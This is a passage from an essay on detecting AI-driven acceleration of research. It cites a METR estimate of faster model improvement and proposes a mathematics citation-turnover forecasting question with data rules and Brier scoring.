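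Their main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind") reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, although other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. So even a direct measure using a company's own records did not confirm the acceleration until a year after it began. The AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the project inferred from METR's report.

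If the November forecast is right, AI could be doing most AI research before anyone can calculate a two-year disruption score for a paper posted this month. Only measures based on new preprints would be quick enough to show the change as it happened. But the forecast is about AI research, and sciences that depend on slow experiments may have more time.

Direct measures such as TasteVal are probably better than turnover at warning that results are about to arrive faster. They don't measure whether people can absorb those results, so they cover only one side of comprehension lag. Turnover can add evidence of whether scientists are changing the works and ideas they rely on.

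### A question worth forecasting

A good forecasting question about turnover would use open data, a list of fixed length and a comparison with the field's own past. Mathematics is a natural choice, because AI has already changed it so much:

> Will the 50 works most cited by mathematics papers from 2025 and the 50 most cited by those from 2027 overlap less than in any of the ten earlier two-year comparisons, 2015 with 2017 through 2024 with 2026?

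The data would come from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers and their citations. On 1 June 2028 the organisers would download the latest full copy and calculate all 11 comparisons from it, so that later corrections to old records affected every year alike. They would count only papers that OpenAlex assigns to mathematics, from journals and archives with papers in every year from 2015 to 2027. This would prevent turnover caused by adding new sources to the database. If two works tied for fiftieth place, the older one would go on the list.

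The threshold is the lowest overlap among the ten earlier comparisons. If that were 31 works, the answer would be yes only at 30 or fewer. The question would resolve on 30 June 2028. Forecasters would have to submit their probabilities by 31 January 2027, when most of the papers that determine the answer would not yet exist.

If nothing had changed, each of the 11 comparisons would be equally likely to have the lowest overlap, so the chance of a yes would be about 9%, or slightly less because ties are possible. Chu and Evans found that the most cited works become more stable as a field grows, which is a reason for a lower estimate. Expecting AI to speed up turnover is a reason for a higher one.

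The organisers would score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% would score 0.49 if the answer was yes and 0.09 if it was no. A forecast of 9% would score 0.83 if the answer was yes and 0.01 if it was no. A good score on one question could be luck, so it would be better to ask the same question about every field in the database and see who beats a constant forecast of 9%.
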